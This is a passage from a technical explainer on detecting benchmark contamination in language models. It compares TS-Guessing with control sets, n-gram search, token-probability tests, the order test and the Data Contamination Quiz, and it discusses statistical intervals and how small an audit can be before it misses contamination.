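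Both models had memorized the text. When Yao and colleagues gave them part of an item as plain text, the models continued it correctly more than 70% of the time. Training on plain text may have left them poor at following an instruction to fill a gap, whereas ChatGPT could still follow it after fine-tuning. So the near-perfect result of Deng and colleagues' fine-tuning check doesn't guarantee that the test works on other models.

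TS-Guessing is even less likely to detect training on a translated benchmark. Yao and colleagues trained separate copies of LLaMA3-8B on MMLU in seven other languages. The copy trained on Spanish answered 81% of the English questions correctly but restored only 1.4% of the hidden English options. The copy trained on Chinese answered 71% correctly and restored 0.8%. A paraphrase should have the same effect if it changes the wording of the options. If a tester suspects a particular translation, masking options in that version would be a more direct check.

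Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can also weaken the signals detectors rely on while leaving the inflated score in place.

A model may not produce a text it has memorized, even when asked. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. TS-Guessing usually allows one attempt per item, so a low hit rate is weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark.

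### Which controls help

The most useful control is a set of similar questions that the model cannot have seen, because the model's hit rate on them estimates g directly. The tester should apply the same filters, prompt, masking rule and scoring to both sets. The control also accounts for clues in the prompt. If web addresses give away masked words in TruthfulQA, addresses added to the new questions should also give away masked words, and the control rate will rise along with the benchmark rate.

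Good controls are hard to find. New questions should cover material as old as the benchmark's, because a model knows less about recent events and will guess less well. People should write them if people wrote the benchmark. Zotos and colleagues found that models invent similar distractors, so a question written by one model may be unusually easy for another to restore. This could have raised GPT-5.4's rate on Islam and colleagues' new questions, which Gemini wrote. Recent exam papers from the same examination boards would suit parts of MMLU, and private exams of any date would work.

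Some supposedly new questions have older versions online, as happened with several AIME problems in 2025. If the model has seen some of the controls, g will be too high and the estimate of c too low. Underestimating c is safer than overestimating it when the aim is to avoid false accusations.

Testers can also give the same items to models from other families. Anand kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of the other families' models on that problem was below 0.5. With 60% of the text visible, this cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flag rate from 22.6% to 11.4% and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's from 8.0% to 1.6%. The method suits TS-Guessing because models tend to produce similar wrong options, so another family's guess shows roughly what the tested model could produce without having seen the item. But it also removes correct flags on items that all the families have memorized. On a benchmark as widely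 copied as MMLU, it could make every model look uncontaminated.

Requiring a minimum length for the hidden text reduces lucky guesses, and Anand suggests at least 15 words. But few multiple-choice options are that long, and longer text also reduces true matches, as the Wikipedia results show. For option masking, it is more practical to report hit rates by length and check whether the gap between benchmark and controls persists among longer options. Word masking cannot meet any such minimum, so it depends entirely on controls.

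Anand recommends exact match over ROUGE-L thresholds and advises against interpreting an average ROUGE-L score without a baseline from unseen items. Using a fixed cut-off such as 0.4 means interpreting the score without that baseline.

With an open-weight model, a tester can also calculate the probability that the model assigns to each hidden option. Comparing these probabilities with those for the controls could reveal memorization that does not show up in a single reply.

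### A worked example

Suppose a model restores 40 of 200 hidden options in a benchmark and 8 of 100 in a control set, scored by exact match. (These numbers are invented.) The rates are 20% and 8%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) = 0.039

so the 95% interval is 12 ± 7.7 points, or about 4 to 20. Newcombe's method, which Cooper and colleagues use when they estimate both rates from samples, gives about 3 to 19. Either way the interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

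The estimate of c is (0.20 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 13%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 21%. That would mean the model had memorized about 26 of the 200 items and guessed another 14 correctly. The calculation does not show which hits were memorized and which were guessed. A hit on any single question is weak evidence, since a model that had never seen the question would get it right about 8% of the time.

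With 400 questions in each set and the same rates, the interval for the difference would narrow to about 7 to 17 points. A small control set can mislead even when it produces no hits, because 0 out of 60 is still compatible with a guess rate of up to 6%.

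## Other contamination detectors and how far they agree

TS-Guessing needs only a model's replies. A tester who can also see the training text, or the probability the model assigns to each token, can gather other kinds of evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* sorts detectors by the access they need, which is practical because a tester usually has too little access to use most of them.

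### Searching the training text

Developers who check their own data usually look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in a benchmark. According to Deng and colleagues, OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, while Google used runs of eight for PaLM and set the contamination threshold at 70% overlap. A long shared run shows that the text was in the training data, but the method misses paraphrases and can raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. A search will find those passages in any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the test's questions are absent.

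Deng and colleagues also searched the Pile and C4 for looser copies. For each benchmark item, they retrieved up to ten documents with the keyword-ranking formula BM25, cut them into 13-token pieces and kept the piece most similar to the item. Volunteers judged 100 items sampled from seven benchmarks and considered 23 contaminated. The volunteers agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But with only 100 items, the 95% interval for the contaminated share is about 16% to 32%, and the figure covers all seven benchmarks together.

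Word overlap alone would have pointed to the wrong benchmark, PIQA. It had the highest score on one overlap measure, SacreBLEU (52 out of 100 for the Pile, against 32 for TruthfulQA), but ChatGPT rated its passages only 2.1 out of 7 for similarity of meaning, against 4.7 for TruthfulQA's. ChatGPT's ratings matched the volunteers' judgements better than the overlap measures did.

The search took two to three minutes per item, so searching for all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions would take three to four weeks. Deng and colleagues consider the search more reliable than TS-Guessing because it finds the text directly. This advantage applies only to models trained on the searched collection, and even those models may not have memorized the item.

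### Reading token probabilities

Anyone running an open-weight model can see the probability it assigns to each token of a text. Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the log probabilities of the least probable K% of tokens. A text the model has not seen usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while a text from its training data should contain fewer. The score has no natural cut-off, so the tester has to compare it with the score for another text.

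Oren and colleagues avoid the need for comparison text by testing whether a model prefers a benchmark's published order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour it. They divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and calculate for each block

s = log p(original order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of s is above zero. Its p-value is the probability that a clean model would show a preference at least this strong by chance. This gives the order test a known false-alarm rate, which TS-Guessing and Min-K% Prob lack.

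To try the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with known test sets. The p-values were below one in ten billion for every test set that appeared at least ten times. The test detected none of the three sets that appeared once, and detection became reliable at about four copies. The test works only if the training data contained the file in its published order, so it would not detect questions scattered across study websites.

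MMLU is difficult for the order test because Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of its 57 subject files are not in random order. They left those out and combined the results for the other 43, which gave p = 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. They treat this as informal evidence of mild contamination, since dropping files breaks the test's guarantee. In the 2023 TS-Guessing run, LLaMa 2-13B and Mistral-7B reproduced almost none of MMLU's hidden options. The results are compatible because the order test adds up many small differences in likelihood between the original and shuffled orders, while TS-Guessing requires exact recall of an individual option.

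### Asking for replies only

Some detectors need only the model's replies, including partial-prompt completion and Chang and colleagues' gap-filling test for books. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) asks the model to recognize a text instead of producing it. GPT-4 makes three copies of a benchmark item, replacing some words with synonyms. The model under test sees the original, the three copies and a "none of these" option, and has to pick the original.

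Models favour some answer positions regardless of content, so Golchin and Surdeanu first run the quiz with four altered copies and no original. They then place the original in each position that the model chose less than a fifth of the time, and take the best result as the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate is

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of originals the model picked and p_e is how often it chose the same position when the original was absent. If a model picks 60 of 100 originals in position B but chose B 12 times without them (invented numbers), the estimate runs from 0.48/0.88, or 55%, to 60%.

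This is the same correction as c = (r − g)/(1 − g) for TS-Guessing, with p_e in place of the guess rate g. But p_e accounts only for a model's preference for a position. If GPT-4's synonyms read less naturally than the original wording, a model that has never seen the item could still pick the original. Controls using items from after the model's training cutoff would show how often this happens.

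Recognizing a text is easier than reproducing it, so the quiz may detect contamination that TS-Guessing misses. The model also replies with only one letter, which avoids filters that stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. Golchin and Surdeanu found more contamination with the quiz than with their earlier method, which asks the model to complete an item, but this is an improvement only if the extra detections are correct.

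### Changing the benchmark itself

DyePack (2025) lets benchmark publishers check for contamination later by adding items whose stored answers follow a random pattern. A model that reproduces the pattern has almost certainly trained on the file. Because the pattern is random, the publishers can calculate the chance that a model not trained on the file would match it.

MMLU-CF (2025) instead uses rewritten questions and keeps its test set private. Rewriting alone offers limited protection. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* examined 20 ways of updating a benchmark, including synonyms, translation and new questions based on the old ones. A good rewrite should not change which questions an uncontaminated model gets right, and training on the original questions should not change how a model answers the rewritten ones. No method did well on both criteria, and none resisted contamination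 significantly better than the unaltered questions across all five benchmarks. A lower score on a rewritten benchmark is weak evidence of contamination, because the new questions may be harder. An unchanged score doesn't rule out contamination either, because having memorized the originals may still help the model.

### Three detectors on the same 14 models

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* also has the most direct comparison between TS-Guessing and other detectors. The researchers screened 14 open models for contamination with TS-Guessing, the order test and Min-K% Prob. They used all three on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, but only the order test and Min-K% Prob on GSM8K.

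| Detector | Rule for a flag | Pairs tested | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guessing | ROUGE-L above 0.4 | 42 | Qwen2.5-3B on ARC-Challenge (0.67) and MMLU (0.41); Gemma-7B on TruthfulQA (0.44) |
| Order test | p below 0.05 | 56 | OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA (0.044) |
| Min-K% Prob | Score at least equal to that for comparison text | 56 | Llama-3.2-1B (−7.97 against −8.72), Gemma-7B (−14.11 against −14.22) and OLMo-7B (−8.27 against −8.27), all on ARC-Challenge |

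The seven flags fell on seven different model-benchmark pairs, but with so few flags, chance alone would probably have produced no overlap either. If the three TS-Guessing flags and the four others had been distributed at random among the 42 pairs that all the detectors covered, the expected overlap would be 3 × 4/42, or about 0.3 pairs.

The full scores are more informative. If TS-Guessing and the order test detected the same exposure, models with high ROUGE-L scores should have low p-values. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between these measures is about −0.2 on ARC-Challenge and close to zero on MMLU and TruthfulQA. This could mean the detectors respond to different things, since a model can learn the wording of individual questions without seeing the file in order. But if most of the models are clean, the scores vary mainly for reasons unrelated to contamination, so no correlation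 would be expected.

Chance could easily explain the order test's only flag, OLMo-7B at p = 0.044. With 56 tests and a threshold of 0.05, uncontaminated models would produce 2.8 flags on average, and the probability of at least one would be 94% if the tests were independent. Correcting for 56 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0009, and OLMo-7B would no longer be flagged.

Most of the other flags depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would leave only the flag for Qwen2.5-3B on ARC-Challenge, and lowering it to 0.3 would add flags for Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B on TruthfulQA. With Min-K% Prob, OLMo-7B's score equaled its threshold and Gemma-7B passed by 0.11. For ARC-Challenge, that threshold was the model's score on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages. Exam questions and encyclopedia articles differ in how predictable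 they are, regardless of a model's training data.

Qwen2.5-3B's score of 0.67 on ARC-Challenge is harder to dismiss, because the next-highest score was 0.27. But the larger 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models scored only 0.27 and 0.22. Models in one series usually share much of their training data, and larger ones tend to memorize more. So either the 3B model's score has a cause other than contamination, or TS-Guessing failed to detect contamination in the two larger models, which the researchers kept as uncontaminated.

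The researchers excluded every model that any detector flagged. This was sensible for their purpose, since wrongly excluding a model did little harm to their work, but it doesn't prove that the remaining ten were clean.

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) also found little agreement, with only weak correlations between the five detectors it ran on four models and eight benchmarks. Contamination from instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, was especially hard to detect.

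### How often detectors are right

Agreement between detectors doesn't prove that they are accurate. Checking accuracy requires models with known training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models and found 201 of 335 verdicts correct, or 60%. They did not test TS-Guessing, so the study gives no error rate for it.

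LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signals, such as how predictable each text is, and compares the suspect texts with similar ones that the model has not seen. On Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, 28 of its 32 verdicts were correct. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which uses a language model to write the comparison texts, got only 12 of 32 right, or 23 when that model was trained on much more text. CoDeC measures how often a model becomes less confident about an item after seeing another from the same dataset. It got 16 of 32 right because it flagged the Pythia test data as well as the training data.

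The results on OLMo 2 were worse. Zarzecki and colleagues used the training and test parts of three benchmarks, and OLMo 2 had trained only on the training part of GSM8K. A detector that always answered "not trained" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 13 and CoDeC in 9.

LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP (a reading benchmark) for all three sizes of OLMo 2. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions in these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference, rather than exposure, triggered the detector. TS-Guessing runs the same risk if its post-cutoff controls differ from the benchmark's questions.

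### Why a small audit can miss contamination

A detector can also fail to flag a contaminated benchmark because the tester used too few questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest contaminated share that an audit would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

c_min ≈ 2.486/(e√m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e, the signal strength, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The table shows the result for several audits.

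| Signal strength e | 100 questions | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

For TS-Guessing with exact match, the signal strength is e = (h − g)/√(g(1 − g)), where h is the hit rate on seen items and g is the guess rate. Suppose a model restores 40% of the options it has seen and correctly guesses 10% of the others. Then e = 0.30/0.30 = 1, and an audit of 100 questions would probably miss contamination of less than a quarter of the benchmark. If the model restores only 25% of the options it has seen, e falls to 0.5 and the smallest detectable share rises to half the benchmark.

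These figures assume the tester already knows the guess rate. Estimating it from 100 control questions reduces the effective size of a 100-question audit to 50, which raises the smallest detectable share from 25% to 35% when e is 1.

The formula is also too optimistic for small audits. Shihab and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of model and text that had passed their checks for a fair comparison. Audits of the size calculated from the formula should have detected contamination 80% of the time, but the actual rates ranged from 1% to 74%. Instead of using the formula, they recommend simulating the planned test on scores from items known to be seen or unseen. Their experiments used detectors based on token probabilities, so the figures for TS-Guessing are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. A negative result from a hundred questions cannot show that a benchmark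 is clean, and anyone who reports one should also give the smallest contaminated share the audit could have detected.

### Which detector to pair with TS-Guessing

A tester who has the training text should first search it for the benchmark questions, then run TS-Guessing separately on the questions found and those not found. If the two groups are similar in subject and option length, a higher hit rate on the questions found suggests that the model memorized them.

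If the tester has access to token probabilities and the benchmark's order is arbitrary, the order test is the best test to pair with TS-Guessing, because its false-alarm rate is known. The tester should lower the p-value threshold to account for every model and benchmark tested. If the order is not arbitrary, or the questions probably spread one by one, the tester can use Min-K% Prob instead, with the post-cutoff controls as comparison text.

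A tester who can see only the model's replies can also run the Data Contamination Quiz on the same questions and controls. If the model picks the original wording far more often for benchmark questions than for controls but restores few hidden options, it may have memorized the questions too weakly to reproduce them.

Benchmark developers can add markers to a new benchmark before release and keep some questions private. Later testers can use the private questions as a control set for TS-Guessing. It is too late to add markers to MMLU and TruthfulQA, because unmarked copies are already on the web.
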